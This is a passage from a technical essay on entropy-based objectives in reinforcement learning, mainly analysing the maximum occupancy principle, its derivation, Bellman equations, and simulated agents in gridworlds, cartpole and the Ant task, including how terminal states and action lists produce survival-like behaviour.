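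*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues that token entropy can be high because the model randomises between plausible words that lead to invalid reasoning. Measuring the entropy of complete answers doesn't solve this, because invalid answers vastly outnumber valid ones, so the easiest way for a model to raise that entropy is to produce more invalid answers.

One response is to preserve variety only among answers that have worked. *DyJR* keeps the model close to a store of recently accepted answers, which raised average accuracy from 29.8% with GRPO to 34.1%.

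Another is to measure uncertainty over units larger than tokens. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) grows a tree of solutions by branching where the model is uncertain. When it chose branching points by token entropy, they clustered in one short stretch of the answer, and the pass rate was 12.0. Requiring a minimum distance of 5% or 10% between the points raised the pass rate to 14.0 and 15.3, respectively. Choosing them by the entropy of whole sentences raised it further, so the clustering was only part of the problem.

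## Entropy without reward and the maximum occupancy principle

In the experiments described so far, a task defined success, and entropy was useful if it helped with the task. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues remove the task in a proposal that first circulated in 2022 and appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Their agent maximises only action-state path entropy, with an action weight $\alpha > 0$ and a transition weight $\beta \ge 0$. They call this the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) because they interpret path entropy as how much of the space of possible action and state sequences, or "path space", the agent occupies.

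### Four conditions on occupancy

The paper derives entropy from a more basic quantity, the occupancy gain $C(p)$, which the agent receives for making a transition of probability $p$. A transition here means taking an action and arriving in a particular next state, so its probability is $\pi(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a)$. The occupancy of a step is the average gain over everything that could happen in it. The gain has to meet four conditions:

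1. It depends only on the probability of the transition.
2. It is larger for less probable transitions.
3. Its derivative is continuous for probabilities between 0 and 1.
4. Occupancy adds up over two-step paths.

If the first step has outcome $j$ with probability $f_j$, and the second step then has outcome $k$ with probability $g_{k|j}$, condition 4 reads

$$\sum_{j,k}f_j\,g_{k|j}\Big[C\big(f_j\,g_{k|j}\big)-C(f_j)-C\big(g_{k|j}\big)\Big] = 0.$$

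Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that $C(p) = -k\ln p$, with $k > 0$, is the only function that meets all four conditions. The average gain is then the entropy, and $k$ only sets the unit.

Additivity rules out most of the candidate functions. For example, $C(p) = 1-p$ is smooth and decreasing, but it is not additive. It gives a fair coin toss an occupancy of 0.5, so two tosses should have an occupancy of 1. But each of the four possible sequences has probability 1/4 and a gain of 0.75, so the average is only 0.75. With $-\ln p$, one toss gives 0.693 and two give 1.386, as additivity requires.

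The proof applies condition 4 to two small Markov chains. One is a state that leads back to itself with certainty. Every path there has probability 1, so $C(1) = C(1)+C(1)$, which means that $C(1) = 0$. In the other chain, the agent reaches a junction with probability $t$ and a dead end otherwise, and from the junction it moves to one of $n$ states with equal probability. The terms for the dead end cancel, leaving

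$$C(t/n) = C(t)+C(1/n).$$

Differentiating with respect to $t$ and multiplying by $t$ gives

$$\frac{t}{n}\,C'\!\Big(\frac{t}{n}\Big) = t\,C'(t).$$

So $x\,C'(x)$ has the same value at $t$ and at $t/n$, for every whole number $n$. We can get from $t$ as close as we like to any other probability by dividing by one whole number and multiplying by another. Since $C'$ is continuous, $x\,C'(x)$ must be a constant, $-k$. Integrating $C'(x) = -k/x$ gives $C(x) = -k\ln x$, with no added constant because $C(1) = 0$. Condition 2 makes $k$ positive.

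Claude Shannon derived entropy as a measure of information in a similar way in 1948. He required the measure to be continuous, to grow with the number of equally likely options and to stay consistent when one choice is split into successive choices. As Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out, their additivity condition is weaker than Shannon's because it concerns only two steps. Their smoothness condition is stronger, and unlike Shannon, they assume that occupancy is an average of gains. That assumption excludes some other measures of spread, such as the Rényi entropy $-\ln\sum p^2$, which also doubles from one fair coin toss to two but isn't an average of gains that each depend on a single probability.

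The argument extends to discounting if we treat $\gamma$ as the probability that the path continues another step. The occupancy of a path of random length must then equal the sum of its steps' occupancies, each weighted by the probability that the path reaches that step. The logarithm is again the only function that satisfies this condition.

### How far the theorem reaches

The paper calls path entropy "the only reasonable way of formalizing MOP". The theorem shows that if occupancy has the four properties, entropy measures it. It doesn't show that any agent seeks occupancy, because none of the conditions concerns what agents want. Someone who believed that animals minimise occupancy could use the same theorem, so the evidence for the principle has to come from behaviour.

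Under condition 1, "occupying space" also loses much of its everyday meaning. The gain depends only on the probability of the transition, so it doesn't matter how often the agent has already visited the next state. In the earlier gridworld, the agent in the sealed cell gives random commands and goes nowhere, yet it gains 1.386 nats at every step. Someone who wanted to measure coverage would reject condition 1, and nothing in the theorem shows that they should accept it.

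Occupancy also does not measure learning. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a five-state problem in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works and the others reveal nothing about it. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, an agent following any optimal MOP policy that depends only on the current state learns the fact with probability 1/3. If two actions lead to equally good futures, these weights make the agent twice as likely to choose an action with two equally likely outcomes as one with a certain outcome, whether or not it learns anything from the result.

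The theorem has a further consequence that the authors don't hold to. Applied to an action and its outcome together, the gain is

$$-\ln\big[\pi(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a)\big] = -\ln\pi(a|s)-\ln p(s'|s,a),$$

so the two entropies get equal weight. After the proof, the paper allows any weights with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$, and its default for the simulations is $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call equal weights a natural choice in their 2026 review, but note that several studies leave out transition entropy.

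In a random environment, leaving out transition entropy ($\beta = 0$) violates condition 1. Suppose one transition has a probability of 1/2 because the agent chose between two actions at random, and another has a probability of 1/2 because the floor is slippery. Condition 1 requires both to have the same gain, 0.693. With $\beta = 0$, the random choice still has a gain of 0.693, but the slip has a gain of zero. A theorem that treated the two probabilities separately could presumably allow unequal weights, but it would not determine their ratio. In a deterministic environment, setting $\beta = 0$ does not violate the condition, because transition entropy is zero whatever its weight.

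### The soft Bellman equation without a reward

Because entropy adds up over steps, the value of a state obeys a Bellman equation. (The group also uses additivity as an argument against objectives based on mutual information, which lack it.) The derivation of the softmax policy carries over unchanged, and the optimal value satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \alpha\ln\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad Q(s,a) = \beta H(S'|s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

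The optimal policy is again $\pi^*(a|s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha\big)$. The only difference from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is that $\beta H(S'|s,a)$ replaces the reward. A terminal state offers one action with one outcome, so its value is zero.

With $\beta = 0$, the MOP agent is a maximum-entropy agent whose reward is zero everywhere. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their Ant this way, by running soft actor-critic with all rewards set to zero.

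Removing the reward also changes the role of the temperature. If we write $V^* = \alpha v$, the equation becomes

$$v(s) = \ln\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}H(S'|s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big).$$

As Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note, the policy depends only on the ratio $\beta/\alpha$, and $\alpha$ just rescales the values. With $\beta = 0$, the policy no longer depends on the temperature. In the earlier choice between a branch with one action and a branch with three, the agent's preference shifted with the temperature because the agent was weighing a reward against entropy. Without the rewards, and still without discounting, it takes the three-action branch 75% of the time at any temperature, as it did with the rewards when the temperature was infinite.

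Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, accordingly write that MOP has "no parameter to tune". Their simulations set $\beta$ to zero "for simplicity", but the discount factor remains, and it can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent has three actions. Two leave it where it is, and the third kills it. The value of being alive, in units of $\alpha$, solves

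$$v = \ln\big(2e^{\gamma v}+1\big),$$

and the agent takes the fatal action with probability $e^{-v}$:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Value $v$ | Probability of the fatal action per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.9 | 6.94 | 1 in 1,034 |
| 0.99 | 69.3 | 1 in $10^{30}$ |

A short-sighted MOP agent is suicidal and a far-sighted one is almost perfectly safe, with the same objective and the same body.

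For continuous actions, the modeller also has to choose the units, and as in soft actor-critic, this choice can determine whether the agent gains anything by staying upright. With eight motors and actions between −1 and 1, the Ant's entropy can be as high as $8\ln 2$ = 5.5 nats per step. If actions ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, its entropy could not exceed zero, and it would gain nothing by staying upright.

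Mylonas and Moreno-Bote extend the Bellman equation to environments that the agent can't fully observe. Their agent walks on a five-by-five grid with two food sources, and it can tell whether a source holds food only when standing on it. The equation stays the same except that a pair $(s,b)$ replaces the state $s$. In this pair, $s$ is the agent's location and energy, and $b$ is its belief about how likely each source is to be full. The program stores beliefs in steps of 0.1 and interpolates between them.

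With a positive $\beta$, this version would reward the agent for gaining information. If a food source is equally likely to be full or empty when the agent arrives, the agent's belief that it is full jumps to 0 or 1, which adds $0.693\beta$ to the objective. While the agent is away from the source, this belief changes predictably and adds nothing. At $\beta = 0$, the agent checks a source only because food will let it go on acting.

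### Solving for the values

To solve the Bellman equation, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define $z_i = \exp(\gamma V(s_i)/\alpha)$ for each state $s_i$ and repeatedly apply

$$z_i^{(n+1)} = \Big(\sum_k w_{ik}\,e^{\beta H_{ik}/\alpha}\prod_j\big(z_j^{(n)}\big)^{p_{ijk}}\Big)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is 1 if action $k$ is available in state $i$ and 0 otherwise, $H_{ik}$ is that action's transition entropy, and $p_{ijk}$ is the probability that it leads to state $j$. The product appears because the exponential of an average is a product of powers.

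In a deterministic environment without discounting, the map counts paths. If we start with $z_i = 1$ everywhere, the first pass gives the number of actions available in each state, the second gives the number of two-step paths, and so on. In the example with the fatal action, the living state has 3 one-step paths, 7 two-step paths and 15 three-step paths, since there is only one way to continue after death. The agent therefore chooses actions in proportion to the number of paths they leave open. Discounting makes distant branches count for less, which keeps the numbers finite.

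The convergence proof starts the iteration from ones, which means assuming that every state has zero value. Since entropies are never negative, no pass can lower the values. The values also can't exceed the discounted sum of the largest possible entropy per step, so they must converge.

For any other positive starting point, let $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest initial entries. After $n$ passes, the new sequence $y$ lies between two multiples of the original one:

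$$u_{\min}^{\gamma^n}z_i^{(n)}\;\le\;y_i^{(n)}\;\le\;u_{\max}^{\gamma^n}z_i^{(n)}.$$

The exponent $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero, so both multipliers approach 1 and every starting point leads to the same limit. In terms of values rather than $z$, this is the earlier convergence argument for soft value iteration, in which each pass multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$. In the example at $\gamma = 0.9$, initial guesses of 0 and 20 both converge to 6.94. The guess of 0 rises to 1.10, 1.85 and 2.45 in the first three passes, and the guess of 20 falls to 18.69 after one.

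The paper also proves that the solution is the best possible policy, not just a point where the gradient vanishes. The alternative would be a policy that never takes some available action, which is equivalent to deleting that action and changing a $w_{ik}$ from 1 to 0. This makes the sum smaller, which can't raise any $z_i$, so such a policy can't do better.

The optimal policy therefore gives every available action some probability, including fatal ones. If an action leads to certain death, the agent takes it with probability $e^{-V^*(s)/\alpha}$. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe MOP as "explicitly excluding transitions to terminal states", but the equation only makes them rare.

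### Absolute entropy and the KL penalty without a reward

Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty changed the agent's preferences moderately when there was a reward, but it changes them drastically when there is none. The penalty $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ can never be positive, and an agent that follows the default policy $\pi_0$ always gets zero, so following the default is optimal and every state has a value of zero. With a uniform default, the agent is a random walker. In the example above, it takes the fatal action one time in three at every discount factor, because being dead has the same value as being alive.

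The iterative map changes only in that $\pi_0(a_k|s_i)$ replaces $w_{ik}$. The default probabilities add up to 1 in every state, whereas the $w_{ik}$ add up to the number of available actions, which is why the MOP agent prefers states with many actions and avoids death.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran the KL agent in a gridworld with four rooms and food, where it quickly died. Normally, an agent next to a wall has fewer than nine actions because it can't choose to walk into the wall. When they gave every living state nine actions, the MOP agent's movement pattern changed, but the KL agent still behaved as a random walker and died.

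The KL divergence from a uniform default over $n$ actions is $\ln n$ minus the action entropy. A MOP agent with $\beta = 0$ is therefore a KL agent that also receives a bonus of $\alpha\ln n$ at each step, where $n$ is the number of actions available in the current state. In the example, the bonus is $1.10\alpha$ per step while the agent is alive and zero when it is dead. The bonus depends on neither the policy nor the transition probabilities, so it is an extrinsic reward by the group's own definition. MOP has no extrinsic reward only if we count the entropy as a single term rather than splitting it this way.

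Moreno-Bote's group would answer that the list of actions describes the agent's body and surroundings, not its preferences. That is reasonable, but the agent behaves the same way under either interpretation. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* makes the related point that MOP in practice contains an implicit constraint. According to Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, this constraint keeps the agent alive.

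A KL agent can reproduce MOP if its default policy spreads its probability over the same full list of commands in every state, including death. In the example, a dead agent then incurs a penalty of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ at every step for not using the three commands. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reply that a default policy that includes impossible actions is hard to justify.

### Mixing reward with action and state entropy

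Putting the reward back into the discounted problem is easy. We add $r(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)$, and the soft Bellman equation holds as before, although the temperature no longer cancels. Grytskyy and colleagues solve a harder problem, in which the second entropy is state-visitation entropy and there is no discounting. Their agent maximises the long-run average of

$$r(s,a)-\alpha\ln\pi(a|s)-\eta\ln p_\pi(s),$$

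where $p_\pi(s)$ is the share of time it spends in state $s$. (The paper writes $\beta$ for the visitation weight $\eta$.) With $r = 0$ and $\eta = 0$, this is the undiscounted counterpart of MOP with $\beta = 0$.

The visitation term complicates the problem because changing the policy in one state can change how rare every other state is. The objective can have several local maxima as a function of the policy. Grytskyy and colleagues therefore optimise the long-run frequencies $p(s,a)$ of state-action pairs. The frequencies must add up to one, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Both constraints are linear, and the objective is concave in $p(s,a)$ for all non-negative weights, so any local maximum is a global one. The policy follows from $\pi(a|s) = p(s,a)/p(s)$.

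If both weights are positive, the constraints can be removed by giving each state a multiplier $V(s)$, which acts as its value. The task is then to choose the $V(s)$ that minimise

$$\eta\ln\sum_s\Big(\sum_a e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}\Big)^{\alpha/\eta}, \qquad A(s,a) = r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')-V(s).$$

The minimum equals the highest achievable average of the combined objective, and the optimal policy is a softmax of $A(s,a)/\alpha$. The optimal frequencies are unique. As both weights go to zero, the solution approaches that of the ordinary average-reward problem. The method also covers KL penalties, which only change the reward.

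The paper's example without rewards has two outer states, from which the agent can go to any other state, and $n$ inner states, from which it can go only to an outer one. According to the paper's equations, for $n = 8$ the agent spends 56% of its time in the outer states if only action entropy counts, 53% if action and visitation entropy have equal weight, and 50% if only visitation entropy counts. 50% is the lowest possible share, because every visit to an inner state leads straight to an outer one. In a simulated room with a narrow corridor, the agent stayed in the room when action entropy had a much larger weight, because it had up to nine actions there and only three in the corridor. When visitation entropy had a much larger weight, the agent spread its time more evenly over the room and the corridor.

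On a ring of states, always moving clockwise maximises visitation entropy, but so do other policies. If action entropy has any positive weight, the only optimal policy is to move clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability.

The method optimises long-run frequencies, so it also implicitly selects where the agent starts. It can assign time to a state the agent could never reach from anywhere else, such as the sealed cell in the gridworld, because doing so raises visitation entropy. The discounted MOP equation instead gives the value of each starting state separately.

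## How terminal states and available actions produce goal-like behaviour

Simulated agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle eat, flee and stay on their feet, although the principle contains no preference for food, safety or balance. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues attribute this behaviour to how they model death. A dead agent can only "stay", so death has a value of zero, while a living agent can still vary its actions and would lose value by dying.

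An agent that must eat to survive can act as if food were its goal. Suppose it has nine actions per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and six units of energy. Each step uses one unit, and the nearest food is five steps away. If the agent moves about freely until it starves, it collects at most 6 × ln 9 ≈ 13 nats of action entropy. If it walks straight to the food, it collects almost nothing on the way, but a long life with nine choices per step then yields up to ln 9 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 220 nats. The softmax policy therefore puts nearly all its probability on the direct route. When the agent has more energy, it can take many detours without starving, so its movements vary again.

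An agent needs some futures to offer more choice than others before its behaviour becomes organised. If every state offers the same number of actions and none is terminal, an agent that maximises only action entropy does best by choosing uniformly at random in every state. Walls can create a difference between futures by removing actions, and objects by adding possibilities. In *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle* (2024), agents are drawn to objects they can play with or use as tools to reach more of their surroundings. Death creates the largest difference because it permanently removes every choice.

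### Four simulated worlds

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in four settings with the transition weight $\beta$ set to zero. They compared each entropy agent with a reward agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives. To give the reward agent some variety, they made it choose a random available action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the best action otherwise. They generally set $\varepsilon$ so that both agents survived equally long on average.

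The simplest world has four rooms of five by five cells, joined by narrow openings. Each room has food in the corner farthest from its openings. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give this world 104 locations and 101 energy levels, which makes 10,504 states. The agent has nine actions in open space (eight directions and staying still) but only four in a food corner, so it has fewer choices while eating. When each feeding step adds 10 units of energy, the agent must spend at least a tenth of its time in these corners to stay alive.

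Over 50,000 steps, the entropy agent used all four rooms. It visited every location, except when the food supplied very little energy. When its energy was low, it headed for the food with almost no variation. The reward agent stayed near one food source most of the time, although its $\varepsilon$ of 0.45 made nearly half its decisions random. An agent that always moved at random starved before it had seen much of the world.

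The next world contains a "mouse", a "cat" and one food source. The mouse has a small home that the cat can't enter, and an obstacle divides the area they share. Eating fills the mouse's energy store, which holds 15 units in the main runs. The state consists of both animals' positions and the mouse's energy level, which gives 12,870 states. The cat moves randomly, but it is about 55 times as likely to step straight towards the mouse as straight away from it.

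The entropy mouse often drew the cat into a chase round the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risked capture when it was close to starving. In 70 episodes of 500 steps, it circled the obstacle about equally often in both directions. The reward mouse, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.06, went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits.

The third setting is the cartpole, a pole hinged to a cart on a short track. The agent "dies" if the cart reaches either end or the pole tilts by more than 36 degrees. Every 0.02 seconds, it chooses a strong or weak push to either side, or no push. With a discount factor of 0.98, it looks about 50 steps ahead, or one second. The entropy agent kept swinging the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. The reward agent held the pole nearly upright. Adding random actions to the reward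 agent, so that both agents survived equally long, made its behaviour only slightly more varied.

In these three settings, the group knew the dynamics and solved for the values numerically, so the behaviour doesn't depend on how well a neural network learned. The Ant was too complex for this, so the group used soft actor-critic with zero reward and a discount factor of 0.999. They trained five agents for 3 million steps each. An episode ended early if the torso's height left the range 0.3 to 1.0.

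The entropy ants travelled much farther from the starting point than the reward ants, which spent long periods hardly moving.

In another version, the ant began with 200 units of energy and used one per step. The food was 2.8 units of distance away, and the ant gained 25 units of energy when it came within 0.5 of it. The agent received its own position, its energy level and the food's position as inputs. The entropy ants went directly to the food, then made irregular trips away from it. They arrived sooner than the reward ants, even though the researchers excluded one of the five reward agents because it often failed to arrive.

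### When the only free choice is a fatal one

How carefully such an agent protects its life depends on how many harmless choices it has. Suppose it has just two actions, a safe one that leaves it where it is and a fatal one. In units of $\alpha$, the value of being alive solves

$$V = \ln\big(1+e^{\gamma V}\big),$$

and the agent takes the fatal action with probability $e^{-V}$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 1.80 and the probability 16.5%, so the agent lives for about six steps on average. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 3.40, the probability is 3.3% and the average life is 30 steps.

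Even the far-sighted agent is reckless, because it can gain entropy in this world only by risking death. An agent that always took the safe action would live forever, but it would never make a choice, so its path entropy would be zero, as it is for a dead agent.

Now split the safe action into two copies with identical effects, such as tapping the left foot or the right. This produces the three-action example of the previous section. The agent can now vary its behaviour without danger, and its chance of dying at each step changes enormously:

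| Actions while alive | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| One safe, one fatal | 16.5% | 3.3% |
| One safe, two fatal copies | 20.4% | 3.9% |
| Two safe copies, one fatal | 0.10% | about 1 in $10^{30}$ |
| Two copies of each | 0.19% | about 2 in $10^{30}$ |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the second safe copy extends the average life from 6 steps to 1,034, although no action has a new effect.

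The copy works exactly like a reward for survival. With two safe copies, the equation becomes

$$V = \ln\big(1+2e^{\gamma V}\big) = \ln\big(1+e^{\ln 2+\gamma V}\big),$$

which is also the equation for an agent that has one safe action and receives a reward of $\ln 2$ each time it takes it. In general, $n$ copies of the safe action are equivalent to a reward of $\alpha\ln n$. A modeller who decides how finely to divide harmless behaviour is therefore also deciding how strongly the agent will cling to life.

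The agent's behaviour also depends on which actions are available in the dead state. If a dead agent kept both of its original actions, even though neither had any effect, death would be as valuable as life, and the agent would choose the fatal action half the time at every discount factor.

This sensitivity to the list of available actions needn't affect whether an agent survives in a richer world. In the four rooms, an agent with plenty of energy usually has many harmless moves and a long horizon, so doubling the list would only reduce an already tiny risk. The list can still affect where the agent goes, as it did when the group gave every living state nine actions. There is no agreed list for a real animal. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues link available actions to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings allow an animal to do, but they leave open how an agent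 finds out which actions it has.

### Continuous actions and their units

For continuous actions, the unit of measurement plays the role of the action count. Suppose an agent sets one motor to any value within a range of width $w$, and values in the top tenth of the range are fatal. With an integral in place of the sum, the value of being alive solves

$$V = \ln\big(0.9\,w\,e^{\gamma V}+0.1\,w\big).$$

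At $\gamma = 0.9$, the results for three ranges are:

| Range of commands | Value of being alive | Chance of death per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 5.88 | 1 in 1,795 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 10 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.18 | 44% |

These could all be the same motor with its commands in different units. In the middle row, the agent chooses evenly across the whole range, as if death made no difference. In the bottom row, it aims for the fatal values because each further step of life would have negative entropy.

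Soft actor-critic gives terminal states a value of zero, which is an arbitrary point on the scale of differential entropy. The agent's incentive to stay alive therefore depends on whether the entropy of a step spent alive is above or below zero.

The action range in the Ant study favoured survival. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues don't list the range, but they used the standard Ant-v4 from the Gymnasium software library, in which each of the eight motor commands runs from −1 to 1. The maximum entropy is then 5.5 nats per step, so with $\gamma = 0.999$ a long life is worth up to 5,545 nats. With any range narrower than −0.5 to 0.5, the ant would do better to fall early, even if the motors delivered the same forces as before.

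Doubling the range of all eight commands has the same effect as adding 5.5 to the ant's reward at each step. A designer could avoid negative values by dividing each command's range into the smallest increments that the motor can distinguish and calculating discrete entropy. The increment size would then determine the strength of the incentive to survive.

### A survival reward with an entropy bonus

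The reward agents in these experiments were a weak baseline. They made random choices as often when close to death as in open space, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues themselves call "state-independent variability". An entropy agent acts randomly mainly in situations where it is safe. Part of the difference between the two agents' behaviour therefore comes from where they act randomly, not from their objectives.

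The reward agents' behaviour also depends on how they handle ties. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent never acts at random, every path on which it stays alive forever earns the same survival reward. The reward cartpole should then be indifferent between balancing the pole and swinging it safely, but it kept the pole upright in the main comparison, which used $\varepsilon = 0$. This is probably because the group calculated values on a grid and interpolated between the points, which can underestimate the value of states near the limits. In the four rooms, the group broke ties by adding a food reward 100,000 times smaller than the survival reward, so an otherwise indifferent agent favours staying near food.

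A closer rival would receive the survival reward together with an entropy bonus. If $E$ is a policy's discounted path entropy, $L$ its discounted lifetime and $r$ the reward per step of life, this agent maximises

$$\alpha E+rL.$$

MOP with $\beta = 0$ is the case $r = 0$. For any $r$, the optimal policy has at least as much entropy as any other policy with the same $L$, because a policy with more would score higher. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say the MOP cartpole has the most appropriate kind of variability for its average lifetime. If variability is measured by entropy, every agent in the family has this property, including those rewarded for surviving.

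If going clockwise around the circuit is slightly better for the mouse's survival, an agent that picks the best action will go clockwise nearly every time. A softmax agent will do so only 52% of the time if the two directions differ in value by $0.1\alpha$, whether or not the values include a survival reward. The 90% figure is therefore evidence of a difference between maximising and softmax choice. An agent with a survival reward and an entropy bonus might also go in both directions about equally often.

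Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared MOP with a maximum-entropy agent in the four rooms, but they rewarded that agent for eating, not for staying alive. It ate often at low temperatures and rarely at high ones, where its behaviour approached that of MOP. The MOP agent, which received no reward, ate often when its energy store was small and rarely when it was large. They conclude that a modeller can obtain goal-directed behaviour without specifying a reward. The dependence on energy counts in favour of MOP, since a biologist can try to measure an animal's energy reserves but has to infer a temperature from its behaviour. The comparison doesn't establish that leaving out a survival reward improves the model.

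For the Ant, adding a survival reward of 1 would raise the most it can earn per step from 5.5 to 6.5. The rival would probably behave much like the MOP ant, though only an experiment could confirm this. Behaviour alone may not distinguish the two theories. Giving every action of a living agent an identical copy has the same effect as adding $\alpha\ln 2$ to the reward for each step it begins alive. An observer who sees only the agent's movements and can't independently count its actions can't tell which change the modeller made.

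### Constraints and penalties

Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that terminal states are not hidden rewards, because a reward function specifies what an agent should accomplish, while terminal states only limit what it can do. They group these limits with other facts about the body, such as an ant's inability to fly. They also suggest that thirst, pain and fatigue may have evolved to warn animals before they get too close to a terminal state.

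They also argue that an infinite negative reward for death would lead to a deterministic policy that keeps the agent very far from danger, whereas MOP leads to "maximal safe path diversity". The claim about the penalty doesn't hold in general, even for an ordinary reward maximiser. If the agent can avoid death with certainty in several ways, all of them earn the same reward, and it has no reason to prefer the one farthest from danger.

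The argument fails once the penalised agent also receives an entropy bonus. A fatal action then has a weight of $e^{-\infty} = 0$ in the softmax, while the safe actions keep positive weights. In the example with two safe copies and one fatal action, the agent chooses each safe copy half the time and never dies. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is 6.93, compared with 6.94 for the MOP agent, which dies about once in 1,034 steps. An infinite penalty combined with an entropy bonus therefore produces the safe, varied behaviour that Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe, which MOP only approximates.

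If no policy is perfectly safe, an agent with an infinite penalty for dying can't rank its policies, because they all have an expected reward of minus infinity. This happens in the world with the cat, where the mouse will starve if it stays at home and there is always some chance that the cat will block the food for too long. A designer would have to choose a finite penalty instead. MOP doesn't need one, because an agent that dies loses the value of its future choices, which the Bellman equation calculates for each state. However, the designer still influences the size of this loss through the action list, as the copied actions in the earlier example show.

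### Whether death has low entropy

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Alex Kiefer questions the idea that death has zero entropy. When a real animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter moves towards thermal equilibrium, a state of high entropy. Death should therefore attract an agent that only maximises entropy. According to Kiefer, MOP agents avoid death only because the modeller has already divided the world into an environment and an agent with actions. That division implicitly requires the agent to keep existing.

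In the simulations with $\beta = 0$, a decaying body would not make death more attractive, because only the entropy of the agent's own choices counts and a dead agent makes none. Decay can make death more attractive when transition entropy also counts. Suppose the earlier agent, with one safe and one fatal action, has a dead body that moves at each step to one of $m$ equally likely conditions. If both kinds of entropy have the same weight, the value of death is $\alpha\ln m/(1-\gamma)$. With $m = 2$, the agent chooses death half the time. With $m = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it does so 72% of the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues exclude this possibility by modelling death as a single state that never changes.

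The dependence that Kiefer identifies remains even if a dead animal's inability to act is simply a fact about its body. The entropy in MOP is the entropy of something the modeller has already identified as an agent, and the modeller also decides when that agent ceases to exist.

The Ant's behaviour can depend heavily on which states are treated as terminal. A fallen ant in the simulator could still move all eight motors, but the experimenters treat a torso height below 0.3 or above 1.0 as death and end the episode. If the simulation continued regardless, the ant would have the same range of commands in every posture. Uniformly random commands would then be optimal whether it was standing or lying on its back, so the objective would not favour learning to walk. An animal that starves, by contrast, does lose its ability to act, so a modeller can use observation to justify treating starvation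 as terminal.

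## Entropy of outcomes, noise and coverage of states

The simulations described so far set the transition weight β to zero, so only the agent's own choices counted. With a positive β, the agent also values uncertain outcomes, including ones over which it has no influence. If two actions lead to equally good futures, it takes one with $m$ equally likely outcomes $m^{\beta/\alpha}$ times as often as one with a certain outcome. With nine outcomes and α = 1, that is about twice as often at β = 0.3 and nine times as often at β = 1. (A negative β would favour predictable outcomes and approximate empowerment, a rival objective.)

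### Three experiments with noise

In one version of the four-room world, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the bottom-right room noisy. Whatever the agent commands there, it ends up at random in its own cell or a neighbouring one. In the middle of the room, the agent still gets 2.20 nats from choosing evenly among nine commands, although the commands have no effect. Each step also has nine equally likely outcomes, which add 0.66 nats at β = 0.3.

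The agent spent more time in the noisy room as β increased and less as the discount factor increased. It can store 100 units of energy, and in the noisy room it reaches the food only by luck. At a discount factor of 0.9, an event 100 steps away has a weight of about 1 in 38,000, so the agent hardly takes starvation into account. At 0.99, the weight is 0.37, which gives the agent good reason to stay where it can reliably find food. Looking further ahead gives the agent a reason to leave the noisy room only because it can starve there.

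In the second experiment, which used the cartpole, each push on the right half of the track failed with probability η, and the cart then moved as if the agent had done nothing. The agent spent more time on this side as β increased, which for some settings shortened its survival considerably. At β = 0, it avoided the noisy side more as η rose. At β = 1, the time it spent there peaked at an intermediate η, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a form of stochastic resonance. We would expect a peak from the entropy formula alone, because the outcome of a push is most uncertain when pushes fail half the time.

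In the third experiment, noise disturbed the Ant in half of its arena, raising or lowering each of the 27 numbers that describe its body by a fixed percentage, with equal probability. Ants with β = 0 were indifferent to noise of 1% but avoided noise of 5% or 7%, which could make them fall. A higher β made the noisy side more attractive at every noise level. The bonus for the noise was the same at all these levels, and would be the same even for imperceptible noise, because entropy depends on how probable the outcomes are and not on how much they differ.

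### The pet behind a fence

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also gave the agent a pet that moves at random on the same five-by-five grid. A fence along the middle column can confine the pet but not the agent, and the agent can open or close it with a lever in one corner. There is no food and no terminal state. At β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, since using the lever is just one more action to choose from. It was open more often as β increased, and nearly all the time at β = 1.

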